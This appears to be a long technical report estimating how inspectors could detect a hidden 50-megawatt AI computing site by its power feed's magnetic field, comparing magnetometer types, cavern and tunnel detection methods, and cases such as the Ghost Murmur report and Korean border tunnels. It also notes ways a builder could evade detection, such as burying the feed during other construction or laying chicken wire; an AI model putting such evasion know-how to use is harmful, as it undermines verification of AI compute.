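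Changes in a grid's load are hard to detect from orbit. Němec and colleagues looked for a drop in DEMETER's signals on weekends, when demand is lower, and found a possible but very weak effect over Europe. Europe's demand falls by tens of gigawatts on a weekend, which is hundreds of times the load of a 50-megawatt site. *Special electromagnetic interference in the ionosphere* reports that harmonic events from China's grid rose suddenly in 2009, when several ultra-high-voltage lines opened. Such lines carry gigawatts, far more than a 50-megawatt site draws.

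### The same feed in two places

Clutter on the ground varies greatly with location. The table compares two cases for the 50-megawatt feed at 132 kilovolts, with its cables in trefoil. In the first, the feed runs 1 kilometer from an average British transmission line. In the second, it supplies a site in a valley with no power lines, 20 kilometers from the nearest one. The table gives the distance from the feed within which the feed's field is stronger than the transmission line's, assuming moist soil and no net current in the transmission line.

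| | Line 1 km away | Line 20 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Field of the transmission line | 1,400 pT | 3.4 pT |
| Range with 1 A of net current in the feed | about 150 m | about 5 km |
| Range with balanced currents only | about 60 m | about 1.3 km |

Even in the valley, the distant line's field is more than 30 times the natural noise in a ten-second measurement. Net current in the transmission line would shorten all these ranges, and nobody outside the utility is likely to know how large that current is.

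An aircraft 100 meters up could search the valley with flight lines 1 kilometer apart, as in the earlier estimates. Near the transmission line, it would need flight lines about 220 meters apart to pass through the zone where one ampere in the feed produces a stronger field than the transmission line does. A feed with no net current would produce a weaker field than the transmission line everywhere along the flight path.

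A builder would probably prefer the site near the transmission line because it needs only about a kilometer of cable. The valley site needs 20 kilometers, which costs more and gives a searcher more cable to find.

### Separating a feed from its surroundings

The ranges in the table assume that the searcher measures only the strength of the field. A searcher who also measures its direction can detect a feed from farther away. A long straight transmission line produces no magnetic field along its own length, so any field in that direction must come from another source, such as a feed running at right angles to the line. The method fails if the builder lays the feed parallel to the line. The searcher must also align the sensor precisely, because an error of one degree adds about 24 picotesla of the line's field to the measurement. The balanced field of the trefoil feed is weaker than that beyond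 about 480 meters. Dumont and colleagues add that one sensor cannot uniquely locate a source, even if it measures all three axes, so a searcher needs at least two.

Two sensors a few meters apart can also measure the field's gradient, the rate at which it changes with distance, which is steeper for nearby sources. At 1 kilometer, the transmission line's gradient is about 2.7 picotesla per meter. One ampere in the feed produces a steeper gradient than that out to about 270 meters, while its field is stronger than the line's only out to 150 meters. For the balanced currents alone, using the gradient instead of the field strength extends the range from 60 meters to about 160.

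Gradient measurements work badly in built-up areas because the nearest sources dominate them. A street cable 50 meters away carrying 5 amperes of net current produces a gradient of 400 picotesla per meter, about 20 times that of one ampere in the feed at 100 meters. The two sensors must also match closely. Over a 10-meter separation, the transmission line's field differs by only 27 picotesla out of 1,400, so a 2 percent calibration difference would produce a false gradient just as large.

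A searcher can also use a grid map to calculate the field that the known lines should produce, subtract it from the measurements and look at what remains. The map gives each line's position, but the calculation also requires its current at the time of the survey. If the estimated current in the transmission line is 10 percent too low, about 140 picotesla of the line's field remains, which is what the feed's balanced currents produce at 200 meters. The field from one ampere of net current in the feed would exceed that error out to more than a kilometer, but an ampere of unrecorded net current in the transmission line could produce a similar signal.

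The map may be unreliable. Satellite pictures show overhead lines but not most buried cables, so a searcher would have to get the buried routes from a utility or the government. Any ordinary buried cable missing from the map would cause a false alarm. A government hiding a site could also label the site's feed on the map as the supply to a real factory. Happer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by starting from a known facility, so they have to account for much less of the grid.

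Repeating a survey at night can help, because the transmission line may carry less current then, while a cluster in steady use draws the same amount. If the line's load halves, the detection range for one ampere of net current in the feed roughly doubles, to about 290 meters. But some lines carry heavy loads at night, and a searcher would need several visits to learn a line's pattern.

Surveys a year or more apart could reveal a new feed without a complete map of existing cables, because the first survey would include all the old ones. The searcher would have to correct for load changes on every nearby line, and would still find many new cables for housing, factories and wind farms. A builder could bury the feed during one of those projects, when a new cable would be expected. If the site was already running during the first survey, later surveys would show no new feed.

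## The Ghost Murmur report and the range of quantum magnetometers

In April 2026 the New York Post reported that the CIA had used a secret sensor called Ghost Murmur to find an American airman in the mountains of Iran by detecting the magnetic field of his heartbeat. A sensor that could do this from miles away could detect a power feed from almost anywhere on Earth. Physicists think the story is almost certainly false. Their main objection, that the heart's field is far too weak at a distance, does not apply to power cables, but another of their objections does.

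### The claim and the rescue

Iran shot down the airman's F-15E fighter south of Isfahan on 2 April. A rescue force recovered the pilot within hours, but the weapons systems officer had landed about five miles away. According to Ynet's *Broken back, no food, Iranian forces closing in* (2026), he climbed toward a 7,000-foot ridge with a broken back and hid there. American forces brought him out nearly two days after the crash.

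The Post's account came from two unnamed sources, according to *What Is Ghost Murmur?*, a Newsweek story reprinted by the Miami Herald. They said that the device detects heartbeats over long distances, that artificial intelligence filters out background noise, and that Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division developed it. TechSpot adds that Lockheed Martin and the military reportedly tested it on Black Hawk helicopters. Newsweek could not verify any of this.

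Officials have said much less. Cooper, Toropin and Amiri (2026), in *‘I’d love to keep that a secret, Mr. President’*, report that CIA director John Ratcliffe credited "exquisite technologies" and that the agency would not say what they were. The 40-mile range attributed to Ghost Murmur seems to come from President Trump. According to Military.com's *Ghost Murmur* (2026), he said American personnel could see "something moving" on a mountainside at night from that far away. He also said they kept a camera on it for 45 minutes, which Defense One (2026) took as a hint of covert surveillance, possibly by a drone.

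The officer also carried a radio beacon. He used it only intermittently, according to a military official quoted in The Irish Times' *‘We got him’* (2026). Even in the Post's version, Ghost Murmur located him after he had come out of hiding to use the beacon. A beacon and a camera would be enough to explain the rescue without a heartbeat sensor.

Later commentary has not supported the claim. In November, Chávez and Yao (2026) wrote in *Quantum's Quietest Branch* that the heartbeat story was almost certainly not what happened, although they are enthusiastic about quantum magnetometers for other military work. The physicist Chad Orzel suspects that officials wanted to protect some other way of tracking the airman. In *On Murmuring Ghosts*, he allows that the real system may have paired a strong artificial signal with a very good detector, and that the story was garbled before it reached the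 press.

### A heartbeat and a power feed at one kilometer

Doctors use the heart's magnetic field to diagnose disease. Veritasium's 2026 video *Debunking a fake news article, because the science is surprisingly satisfying* gives its strength as 50 to 100 picotesla at the chest. In Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?*, John Wikswo, who has measured hearts since the 1970s, describes the field as just barely detectable 10 centimeters from its source. At a distance the heart acts as a magnetic dipole, so the field at one meter is a thousandth as strong as at 10 centimeters.

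The table compares the heart's magnetic field, starting from 50 picotesla at 10 centimeters, with the field of the 50-megawatt feed at 132 kilovolts, with its cables in trefoil. The 10-kilometer value for net current accounts for moist soil.

| Source | 100 m | 1 km | 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human heart | 5 × 10⁻⁸ pT | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ pT | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ pT |
| Feed, balanced currents | 500 pT | 5 pT | 0.05 pT |
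| Feed, 1 A of net current | 2,000 pT | 200 pT | 2 pT |

At 1 kilometer, the feed's balanced field is a hundred billion times stronger than the heart's. The most sensitive magnetometers have a noise floor of about 0.0001 picotesla per root hertz. Even if the heart beat at a perfectly constant rate, one of these magnetometers would have to measure for more than 100,000 years before the signal from a heart 1 kilometer away equaled the instrument's noise. By contrast, a feed 300 meters away produces about the same field as a heart produces at the surface of the chest.

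The critics' doubts about distance therefore do not apply to cables, but their point about similar signals from other sources does. Orzel told Scientific American that a heartbeat sensor would also have to contend with "the heartbeats of the sheep and dogs and jackrabbits". For a power feed, the similar signals would come from all the other cables on the grid, which carry current alternating at the same frequency. The Post's source said that Ghost Murmur worked best in remote places with little clutter. The same would be true of any search for a feed, whether or not the rest of the report is accurate.

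### How the sensors work

An induction coil is the simplest magnetometer for alternating fields. A changing field creates a voltage in a loop of wire, in proportion to the loop's area, the number of turns and the frequency. The first recording of a heart's magnetic field used coils with two million turns each. A steady field creates no voltage in a stationary coil, so the Earth's field does not affect the measurement unless the coil rotates.

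The random motion of electrons in the wire sets a minimum noise level for a coil. For a thin circular coil, expressed as a magnetic field, it is

noise = √(4kTρ ÷ V) ÷ (πfa)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, ρ the resistivity of copper, V the volume of copper, f the frequency and a the coil's radius. The number of turns cancels out. At 50 hertz and room temperature, a coil 1 meter across with 1 kilogram of copper has a noise floor of about 0.02 picotesla per root hertz. A coil 10 centimeters across with 100 grams of copper has one of about 0.6. The amplifier adds some noise to both.

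A fluxgate can also measure steady fields. An alternating current drives its magnetic core to saturation in one direction and then the other, and any outside field makes the two halves of the cycle unequal. *Precision Magnetometers for Aerospace Applications* (Bennett, Vyhnalek and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical noise floor of about 10 picotesla per root hertz. *A Signal Analysis Framework for Unshielded Room-Temperature Magnetocardiography* (2026) cites a 2020 fluxgate design with noise of 1 picotesla.

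The Earth's field can make a fluxgate less precise. The fluxgates on NASA's MAVEN spacecraft, which orbits Mars, recorded in steps of 15 picotesla over a range of ±512 nanotesla, but in steps of 2,000 picotesla over the range wide enough for tests in the Earth's field. Better digital converters or a coil that cancels the steady field can reduce this problem, but a fluxgate may still be noisier outdoors than when measured inside a shield.

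An optically pumped magnetometer uses a gas such as helium in a glass cell. Light aligns the spins of the atoms, which behave like tiny magnets, and a radio signal flips them when its frequency matches the gap between two energy levels. The gap is proportional to the magnetic field. For helium, the matching frequency is 28 hertz per nanotesla, or about 1.4 megahertz in the Earth's field. Adding a field of 5 picotesla along the Earth's field shifts the frequency by 0.14 hertz. Because the frequency depends on the field's total strength, rotating the sensor changes the reading very little.

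Navies already hunt submarines with this kind of quantum sensor. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025) gives noise of 0.3 to 1 picotesla per root hertz for the design that CAE uses in its submarine detector. To record a power-line signal, such an instrument must take more than 100 readings a second on a 50-hertz grid, or more than 120 on a 60-hertz grid.

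A more sensitive type, the SERF magnetometer, uses a dense vapor in almost no magnetic field, where collisions between atoms stop scrambling their spins. Coy puts its noise near 0.0001 picotesla per root hertz but notes that it needs shielding and has a narrow bandwidth and range. Metal shielding that blocks the Earth's field would also block most of the feed's field. An operator outdoors would instead have to cancel the Earth's field with coils, without the current in the coils adding noise.

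A diamond magnetometer, the type in the Post's story, relies on defects in the crystal where a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom. Green laser light makes these defects glow red, and the glow dims when microwaves at about 2.87 gigahertz flip the spins of electrons trapped there. A magnetic field splits this frequency in two, and the size of the split gives the field's strength. The sensor works at room temperature and in the Earth's field, but its resonance is much broader than that of a gas, which makes a tiny shift harder to measure.

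SQUIDs, which are superconducting loops, reach a sensitivity of about 0.001 picotesla per root hertz. They have to stay extremely cold, and *Four Generations of Quantum Biomedical Sensors* (2026) says cooling and shielding still limit their use in hospitals.

### Noise floors compared

The table's last column gives the time needed for the balanced field of the trefoil feed at 1 kilometer to reach five times the sensor's noise, ignoring clutter and assuming that the sensor is aligned with the feed's field.

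| Sensor | Noise per root hertz | Use in the Earth's field | Time to detect the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coil, 1 m across | 0.02 pT, calculated | Yes, if still | Under 1 second |
| Typical fluxgate | 10 pT | Yes | 90 seconds |
| Low-noise fluxgate | 1 pT | Yes | 1 second |
| Optically pumped helium | 0.3–1 pT | Yes | Up to 1 second |
| Diamond | 3 pT | Yes | 8 seconds |
| SERF | 0.0001 pT | Only if canceled | Under 1 second |
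| SQUID | 0.001 pT | Difficult, needs cooling | Under 1 second |

The diamond figure comes from *A Highly Sensitive Diamond NV Magnetometer Using Ramsey Interferometry* (2026), which reports a sensitivity of 2.93 picotesla per root hertz between 100 and 400 hertz. That band includes several grid harmonics but not the main signal at 50 or 60 hertz, where the noise may be higher. The sensor's active area is less than a millimeter across, which helps in mapping a nerve but not in detecting a cable a kilometer away.

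NIST, the US standards institute, says quantum magnetometers are much more sensitive than classical ones such as compasses and fluxgates. That is true of the best quantum instruments, but a large coil has less noise at grid frequency than the helium and diamond sensors. A government that wanted to measure a feed's field from a fixed point on the ground could have done so decades ago.

### What a tenfold better sensor adds

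Coy calculates that making a magnetometer ten times more sensitive would little more than double its range against a submarine, because the submarine is a dipole. The gain would be larger for a cable. If sensor noise were the only limit, the range would grow by a factor of 3.2 for balanced currents. For net current, the factor would be up to ten near the cable and about 3.2 farther away, where the return current in the soil matters.

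In practice, noise from outside the sensor usually limits detection before the sensor's own noise does. Coy cites a study of an airborne SQUID whose readings still fluctuated by about 10 picotesla after the researchers had corrected for noise. Coy's formula gives a range of roughly 10 kilometers against a submarine if a SQUID can detect 0.1 picotesla, but less than 3 kilometers if the limit is 10 picotesla. CAE claims 1.2 kilometers for its helium instrument. The fluctuations in the SQUID's readings are slower than a grid signal, so the same sensor might do better at 50 hertz.

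Apart from sensor noise, clutter is the main limit on how far away a power feed can be detected. The table combines the earlier clutter estimates with the range each sensor's noise would allow in a ten-second measurement over moist soil.

| What limits the range | 1 A of net current | Balanced currents only |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of a 10 pT fluxgate | 3.5 km | 600 m |
| Noise of a 0.3 pT helium sensor | 20 km | 3.4 km |
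| Clutter, nearest line 20 km away | 5 km | 1.3 km |
| Clutter, transmission line 1 km away | 150 m | 60 m |

A searcher can detect a feed only within the sensor's range or the clutter range, whichever is shorter. Near the transmission line, the fluxgate and the more sensitive helium sensor both reach 150 meters for net current. In the remote valley, the helium sensor extends the range from 3.5 to 5 kilometers for net current, and from 600 meters to 1.3 kilometers for balanced currents. Any sensor with noise below about 2 picotesla per root hertz would reach those limits, and a further thousandfold improvement would not extend them if the searcher measured only the field's strength.

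More sensitivity would help a searcher who used two sensors to measure the field's gradient. In the valley, 1 kilometer from the feed, the balanced field differs by about 0.1 picotesla between two sensors 10 meters apart. The distant transmission line's field differs by only about 0.003 picotesla, so the feed is much easier to distinguish. Detecting the 0.1-picotesla difference in ten seconds requires a noise floor of about 0.05 picotesla per root hertz in each sensor, which a large coil or a SQUID could provide. The two sensors must also agree to within a percent or two. Near the transmission line, the differences are hundreds of times larger, and matching the sensors matters more than lowering their noise.

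### Drones and remote terrain

The best argument for quantum sensors on aircraft is that they tolerate rotation. A helium sensor measures total field strength, so it may perform better than a coil on a vibrating drone, even if the coil has a much lower noise floor.

A magnetometer's size and weight also matter. Bennett and colleagues note that NASA left magnetometers off Dragonfly, its drone for Saturn's moon Titan, because they were too large and heavy. Optical magnetometers, including the gas and diamond types, are shrinking quickly and need no cryogenic cooling. If the 2026 diamond sensor had as little noise at 50 hertz as at 100, it could detect the trefoil feed's balanced field from 500 meters in about half a second. An ordinary fluxgate would need five or six seconds, during which a fixed-wing drone at 80 kilometers per hour would travel about 120 meters. The faster detection would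 help on a long survey but would hardly change the spacing between flight lines.

Claims for quantum sensing are often much broader. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* predicts that it will radically change war and could nullify weapons that depend on stealth. Coy expects gradual improvement, partly because quantum magnetometers are already in service, and this view fits power feeds better. Chávez and Yao suggest treating the instruments as payloads that commanders can add to the missions where they help most. For a hidden site, that would mean low flights over remote country, where a small total-field sensor could find a cable that a vibrating fluxgate might miss. In an industrial district, the money would be better spent on more flights and a better map of the grid.

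## Surveys that find a tunnel by its wiring

The United States has funded research on finding hidden tunnels since the Vietnam War. Some of the most successful surveys detected the cables, rails and pipes inside a tunnel rather than the empty space around them. These tests come closest to directly comparing how easy it is to detect a site's wiring and its cavern, although in almost all of them the crew already knew where the tunnel was.

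### Inducing a current in the wiring

*Detection and Imaging of Underground Structures by Exploiting ELF/VLF Radiowaves* (Stolarczyk, 2000), a report for the US Air Force, describes the method. A transmitter sends out a radio wave, usually at a few kilohertz to a few tens of kilohertz, which is low enough to pass through tens of meters of soil or rock. The wave's electric field drives a current in any long conductor it meets. That current produces a secondary magnetic field, which a receiver on the surface can measure. Most tunnels contain suitable conductors, because standard mining practice is to install power cables, telephone lines, rails, compressed-air pipes and ventilation tubing stiffened with wire.

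The current in a long, thin conductor is approximately

I ≈ 2πE ÷ (ωμ0 × ln(1/ka))

where E is the electric field along the conductor, ω is 2π times the frequency, a is the conductor's radius, and k is about 1.4 divided by the skin depth. The logarithm changes slowly, so the current is roughly proportional to the field and inversely proportional to the frequency. Measurements in a Colorado test mine confirmed that lower frequencies induce more current. If the transmitter is a nearby loop antenna, however, its electric field also weakens as the frequency falls, so there is a best frequency somewhere in between.

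The induced current can travel far, losing less than 1 decibel (about 11 percent) per kilometer at 50 kilohertz. It spreads through the tunnel's network of conductors and out along the power and telephone cables at the entrance. Open switches don't stop it, because the earthing conductor bypasses them.

The receiver has to pick out the secondary field from the transmitter's own field, which is 10 to 100 times stronger according to *Detection of Underground Tunnels with a Synchronized Electromagnetic Wave Gradiometer* (Stolarczyk, Troublefield and Battis, 2005). The instrument in that paper, a gradiometer, uses two coils a few meters apart, wound in opposite directions. A distant transmitter induces almost equal and opposite voltages in the coils, which nearly cancel. A nearby cable induces unequal voltages, so some signal remains. The gradiometer suppressed the transmitter's field by a factor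 of more than 3,000.

As the operator walks across a buried conductor, the signal rises to a peak, drops almost to zero directly above it and rises to a second peak. For a single long wire, the depth is 0.87 (√3/2) times the distance between the peaks. Stolarczyk's crew also tried the instrument on an overhead line with wires 7.6 and 8.8 meters above the ground. The peaks were about 9 meters apart, which gives a height of 7.9 meters.

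### Results in the field

*An Electromagnetic Induction Method for Underground Target Detection and Characterization* (Bartel and Cress, 1997) describes tests of a gradiometer at two sites in Nevada for Sandia National Laboratories. *Tunnel detection using the radio imaging method at the Otay Mesa site* (Mahrer and Mondt, 1994) describes a survey of a drug-smuggling tunnel near San Diego. Stolarczyk's company, which built Sandia's gradiometer, later returned to Otay Mesa and surveyed other tunnels in New Mexico and Alaska.

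| Site | Depth | Frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Chamber, Nevada | 5 m | 30 kHz | Detected, despite cables on the ground |
| Yucca Mountain tunnel, Nevada | 30 m | 5 kHz | Detected, but position uncertain |
| Otay Mesa tunnel, 1994 paper | 14 m | 22 kHz to 15 MHz | Detected |
| Otay Mesa tunnel, 1999 survey | 10–16 m | Kilohertz range | Detected, with depth errors of 0 to 31% |
| Suspected second tunnel, Otay Mesa | 15–18 m, estimated | Kilohertz range | Signal found, but drilling hit no tunnel |
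| Permafrost Tunnel, Alaska | Shallow | 10 kHz | Surface cable often hid the tunnel |
| Railroad tunnel, New Mexico | 21 m | 20 kHz | Detected, estimated depth 24 m |
| Delta mine, Alaska | 30 m | 2 and 20 kHz | Detected, estimated depth 26 m |

The 1999 survey of the Otay Mesa tunnel is good evidence that the wiring matters. The tunnel was only about 1.2 meters high and had a three-phase power cable along one wall. Operators could see the signal as they walked across the tunnel, without further processing. On all seven crossings that Stolarczyk lists, the estimated depth was about right or too great. An earlier Army study of the same tunnel found that its conductors gave the strongest signal. Equipment lowered into boreholes could detect the tunnel at 15 megahertz without using the conductors, but ground-penetrating radar above 20 megahertz failed.

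The results at Yucca Mountain were less clear, even though that tunnel was 10 meters across and held railroad tracks, power cables and pipes. The signal's phase changed sharply above the tunnel, as expected, but its strength did not follow the predicted pattern. After processing, the tunnel appeared to be more than 20 meters from its presumed position at either end of the surveyed area. Another instrument, designed for shallow targets, had clearly detected the Cloud Chamber but missed this tunnel.

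At the Permafrost Tunnel, a power cable on the surface gave a stronger signal than the tunnel on four of the five survey lines. The crew knew about the cable and could discount it, but a searcher without a map might have started digging under it.

A failure rate cannot be calculated from these tests, because the crews mostly surveyed tunnels they already knew about. The suspected second tunnel at Otay Mesa is the only case that resembles a search. Informants had told the Border Patrol about other tunnels in the area, and the gradiometer recorded an unusual signal between the two border fences. Drilling brought up traces of a cement layer but did not hit a tunnel. Stolarczyk suggests that smugglers may have filled the tunnel in, but a false alarm is at least as likely.

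Stolarczyk and colleagues concede that most of their test sites were "relatively benign". In towns, overhead wires appear as false targets, although repeated passes over the same ground at different frequencies can often help identify them.

### Induced current and the site's own current

In this active method, the surveyor supplies the current, whereas the passive power-feed searches discussed earlier rely on current that the site draws from the grid. An active ground survey can therefore detect an idle cable, as can airborne surveys that carry a transmitter. It can also use a frequency well away from 50 or 60 hertz, where the grid produces less interference.

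However, the induced current is tiny. Stolarczyk proposes using distant transmitters where a crew cannot bring its own, including a US Navy station in Washington state whose signal measured 2.6 millivolts per meter in Nevada. Over moist soil, only about 1 percent of such a field is horizontal. At 25 kilohertz, the formula gives less than 0.1 milliampere in a cable 20 meters down, and a secondary field of roughly half a picotesla at the surface. A net current of one ampere in a working feed is more than 10,000 times larger than the induced current.

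This difference in current is one reason active surveys work only at close range. Bartel and Cress expect the technique to be useful over areas of a few square kilometers, with receivers within hundreds of feet of the suspected site. They also think the surveys would probably have to be done openly, as in the UN inspections of Iraq.

In two of the Alaskan tests, at the Permafrost Tunnel and the Silver Fox Mine, the crew placed the transmitter at the entrance, next to the tunnel's own power lines. This gave the strongest possible current, but it required the crew to know where the wiring was before the survey began. The tests therefore resemble tracing a known cable more than searching for a hidden tunnel. They do suggest that inspectors who have already found a power feed could use it to map a site. A current injected into the feed outside the fence could spread through the conductors inside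 the mountain and reveal the layout of the tunnels, though any transformer on the way would weaken it.

A builder can also block the active method cheaply. Happer and colleagues say a layer of chicken wire on or just below the surface would prevent imaging. Such a thin mesh would block much less of a feed's own 50-hertz field, because low frequencies induce weaker currents in the mesh.

### Detecting the empty space

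Radio waves can also detect a void, because air conducts electricity less well than rock. Happer and colleagues write that, from experience in oil and mineral exploration, low-frequency methods can detect a structure up to about three times its diameter away if it is no more than a few skin depths down. By this rule, a survey should detect the small Otay Mesa tunnel only down to about 4 meters. The gradiometer detected it at depths of up to 16 meters, presumably because of the wiring.

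Two other tests exceeded the rule by a wide margin. The company Advanced Power Technologies detected an abandoned Alaskan mine tunnel 2.5 meters across and 25 meters down. It also detected a tunnel in Texas, 5 meters across and 55 to 60 meters down, built for the canceled Superconducting Super Collider. Those depths are 10 to 12 times the tunnels' diameters. Happer and colleagues were cautious about the results because the company knew where both tunnels were, and a later test in Texas was less successful at determining the depth. Leftover metal and reinforced concrete could also have made the tunnels easier to detect.

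Even an abandoned tunnel may conduct electricity. Stolarczyk and colleagues report that water and dissolved salts commonly make the floor of a tunnel three to ten times more conductive than the surrounding ground. In New Mexico, their gradiometer recorded a second dip at an old railroad tunnel without rails or cables. That tunnel is only about 12 meters from the working one, so the dip is weak evidence that the method can detect a bare tunnel on its own.

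Gravity provides a way to detect a cavern that does not depend on electricity at all. A gravity gradiometer measures how quickly the pull of gravity changes with height, in units called eotvos. One eotvos is a change of one ten-billionth of normal gravity per meter. For a long tunnel of radius R in rock of density ρ, the gradient at a distance r from the tunnel's axis is

gradient = 2πGρ × (R ÷ r)²

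where G is the gravitational constant. In 1999 Happer and colleagues gave a detection limit of 0.5 to 1 eotvos for instruments on ships and aircraft. At 1 eotvos, an aircraft flying at 100 meters could detect a tunnel with a radius of 5 meters at a depth of 45 meters. This is a calculated range, not the result of a flight test, and Happer and colleagues still rated the method "uncertain".

A hidden data center would need a larger space. Suppose the 50-megawatt cluster occupies a cavern 20 meters across and 150 meters long, in rock 2.7 times as dense as water. Allowing for the cavern's limited length, the gravity gradient falls to 1 eotvos about 250 meters from the cavern's center. An aircraft could therefore detect the cavern from 150 meters up if its center were 100 meters underground. If the center were more than 250 meters down, even an instrument on the ground would miss it.

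### The feed and the cavern compared

The table combines these figures with the earlier ranges for the 50-megawatt feed at 132 kilovolts, with its cables in trefoil. The ranges for the feed allow for clutter from the nearest transmission line, but the gravity figure does not allow for variations in the rock.

| Target | Method | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavern 20 m across | Low-frequency radio waves | 60 m | Rule of thumb |
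| The same cavern | Gravity gradient of 1 eotvos | 250 m | Calculation |
| Wiring inside a tunnel | Induced current | About 30 m | Field tests |
| Feed with 1 A of net current, remote valley | Passive magnetic | 5 km | Calculation |
| Feed with balanced currents only, remote valley | Passive magnetic | 1.3 km | Calculation |
| Feed with 1 A of net current, 1 km from a transmission line | Passive magnetic | 150 m | Calculation |
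| Feed with balanced currents only, 1 km from a transmission line | Passive magnetic | 60 m | Calculation |

In remote country, the feed can be detected from 5 to 20 times as far away as the cavern can. An aircraft could search for the feed along flight lines 1 kilometer apart. To search for the cavern, an aircraft flying at 100 meters would need lines about 200 meters apart, which is five times as much flying.

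Near a transmission line, the feed has no such advantage. A search for one ampere of net current there also needs flight lines about 220 meters apart, and a feed with only balanced currents is harder to detect than the void. Power lines have a negligible effect on gravity, so a gravity survey works as well beside a substation as in an empty valley. It also works whether or not the chips are running.

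The strength of the evidence a detection provides matters as much as the detection range. Heavily loaded cables are common, so finding one is weak evidence of a hidden site. Few projects leave a void as large as this 47,000-cubic-meter cavern, so an inspector would have far fewer voids than cables to check, though a government can usually explain such a void as a mine, a road tunnel or a military bunker. A heavily loaded cable leading to an undeclared void would be much stronger evidence than either one alone.

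Gravity surveys also produce false alarms. A long body of rock that is 10 percent lighter than its surroundings and 3.2 times as wide as a tunnel produces the same gradient as the empty tunnel at the same distance. The University of Mississippi's National Center for Physical Acoustics warns in *Seismic Tunnel Detection* that natural variations in the ground can produce a significant number of anomalies with any technique. Stolarczyk called this problem "geologic" noise in *Clandestine Tunnel Detection with Long and Short Wavelength Limit Electromagnetic Wave Scattering* (1990). Unlike clutter from cables, this noise does not vary with the time of day, so repeating the survey at night would not help remove it.

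### Tunnels under the Korean border

The longest real search for tunnels took place in Korea, where North Korea dug under the demilitarized zone that separates it from the South. Happer and colleagues report that the search involved hundreds of people from the South Korean and US armies, who found four tunnels between 1974 and 1990. Defectors said North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s.

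The searchers drilled holes hundreds of feet deep, listened for digging and sent radio waves between boreholes. But Happer and colleagues conclude that the searchers found the tunnels mainly through defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. The instruments mostly helped to locate a tunnel that a defector had already described. Stolarczyk says that searchers found one tunnel because the snow above it melted in an unusual pattern. Borehole equipment did detect the fourth tunnel, though Stolarczyk and colleagues agree that intelligence was the main reason for the discoveries overall.

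North Korea also tried to defeat the search, for example by holding artillery practice to cover the sound of blasting. Happer and colleagues say that structures deeper than about 30 meters are very hard to find, even with years of effort and access to the ground above. The searchers in Korea knew which strip of land every tunnel had to cross, an advantage that inspectors looking for a hidden AI site might lack.

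The search for infiltration tunnels in Korea is a poor test of whether inspectors could find a power feed. An infiltration tunnel needs little more than lights and ventilation, while a 50-megawatt cluster needs a permanent supply large enough for a town. The search is a better guide to whether inspectors could find the cavern itself, and it suggests that this would be hard.

### Progress since 1999

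Gradiometers have become easier to use. The one that Bartel and Cress tested needed fiber-optic cables between the transmitter, the receiver and a computer, which made fieldwork cumbersome. Stolarczyk's later model locked on to the transmitter's signal by radio. *Practical electromagnetic gradiometer* (Stolarczyk, Uhl and Valentine, 2017) is a patent for a version on a boom about 3 meters long that one person can carry. An earlier patent application, *Aerial Detection of Threatening Military Devices* (Bausov, Main and Stolarczyk, 2008), describes a gradiometer in a foam pod towed behind an aircraft. That could speed up a search, but a patent application is not evidence that the design works in flight.

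The detection range of gravity sensors grows more slowly than their sensitivity. In 1999 developers were working on instruments with a theoretical resolution of 0.1 eotvos, ten times finer than the limit used above. Such an instrument could detect the 150-meter cavern from about 550 meters away instead of 250, but small variations in the rock would also affect it more.

These improvements had helped little in practice at the US border with Mexico. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2012) found that the border agency had no technology that could detect tunnels routinely and accurately. GAO's *Border Security* (2017) counts 67 tunnels discovered in fiscal years 2011 to 2016. According to an audit quoted by the San Diego Reader in 2021, agents had found about 190 tunnels since 1990 by watching traffic, investigating crimes and patrolling. HSToday reported that the government approved a network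 of permanent underground sensors in January 2020, but the audit found that the agency still lacked adequate technology.

Ground-penetrating radar has had mixed results in finding tunnels in Calexico, California. HeraldNet's *Technology not best way to find illegal tunnels* describes a radar survey that led officials to a spot behind an apartment building, where they drilled in 2004 and found only a water shaft. Nearly a year later, radar helped them find a tunnel nearby. Kirkendall, in *Enhanced Tunnel Detection with Multiple Sensor Technologies*, concludes that no single type of sensor has proved effective for more than a small subset of tunnels. The study tested a way to combine simulated sensor readings with maps of places where a tunnel entrance could be hidden.

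Smugglers still build tunnels that contain conductors. In June 2026, US prosecutors announced charges over a tunnel from Tijuana to a shop in Otay Mesa, the district where crews had tested the gradiometer decades earlier. The tunnel was about 600 meters long and had electricity, ventilation and a rail (Leclerc, *Ce tunnel de 600 mètres entre le Mexique et la Californie*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendants smuggled more than $45 million worth of cocaine (East Idaho News, *'Sophisticated' tunnel used to smuggle over $45 million worth of cocaine*, 2026). The following month, *Narcotúneles de México a EE.UU., en la mira de Trump* (Diario de Yucatán, 2026) reported that the United States would spend millions more on finding and destroying such tunnels.

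## Ground sensors near cables, transformers and machinery

Inspectors who can walk up to a suspected site can measure the magnetic field of its power feed much more easily than an aircraft crew can. Two meters from the 50-megawatt feed at 132 kilovolts, with its cables in trefoil, the balanced field is about 1.3 microtesla, about 250,000 times stronger than at 1 kilometer. Utility crews trace live cables at this distance every day. Determining how much current a cable carries and ruling out another cable nearby are harder.

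### How a cable locator works

A cable locator is a handheld receiver with coils inside. *Underground Utilities*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes two ways to use it. In passive mode, the receiver picks up the field of the current already flowing in the cable. In active mode, the operator uses a transmitter to send a signal into the cable. The operator sweeps the receiver from side to side and listens for a tone that is loudest directly over the cable.

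A coil responds only to the part of the field that points along its axis, so the crew has to scan the ground in two perpendicular directions. FHWA gives a typical spacing of 1.5 meters between scan lines. Covering a square kilometer in both directions at that spacing would take more than 1,300 kilometers of walking, which rules out locators for a wide search.

Many locators have two coils, one above the other, and calculate depth from the difference between their readings. If the lower coil measures B₁ and the upper coil B₂, and the coils are a distance d apart, the depth of a single wire below the lower coil is

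depth = d ÷ (B₁/B₂ − 1)

For a balanced three-phase cable, whose field falls with the square of distance, it is approximately

depth = d ÷ (√(B₁/B₂) − 1)

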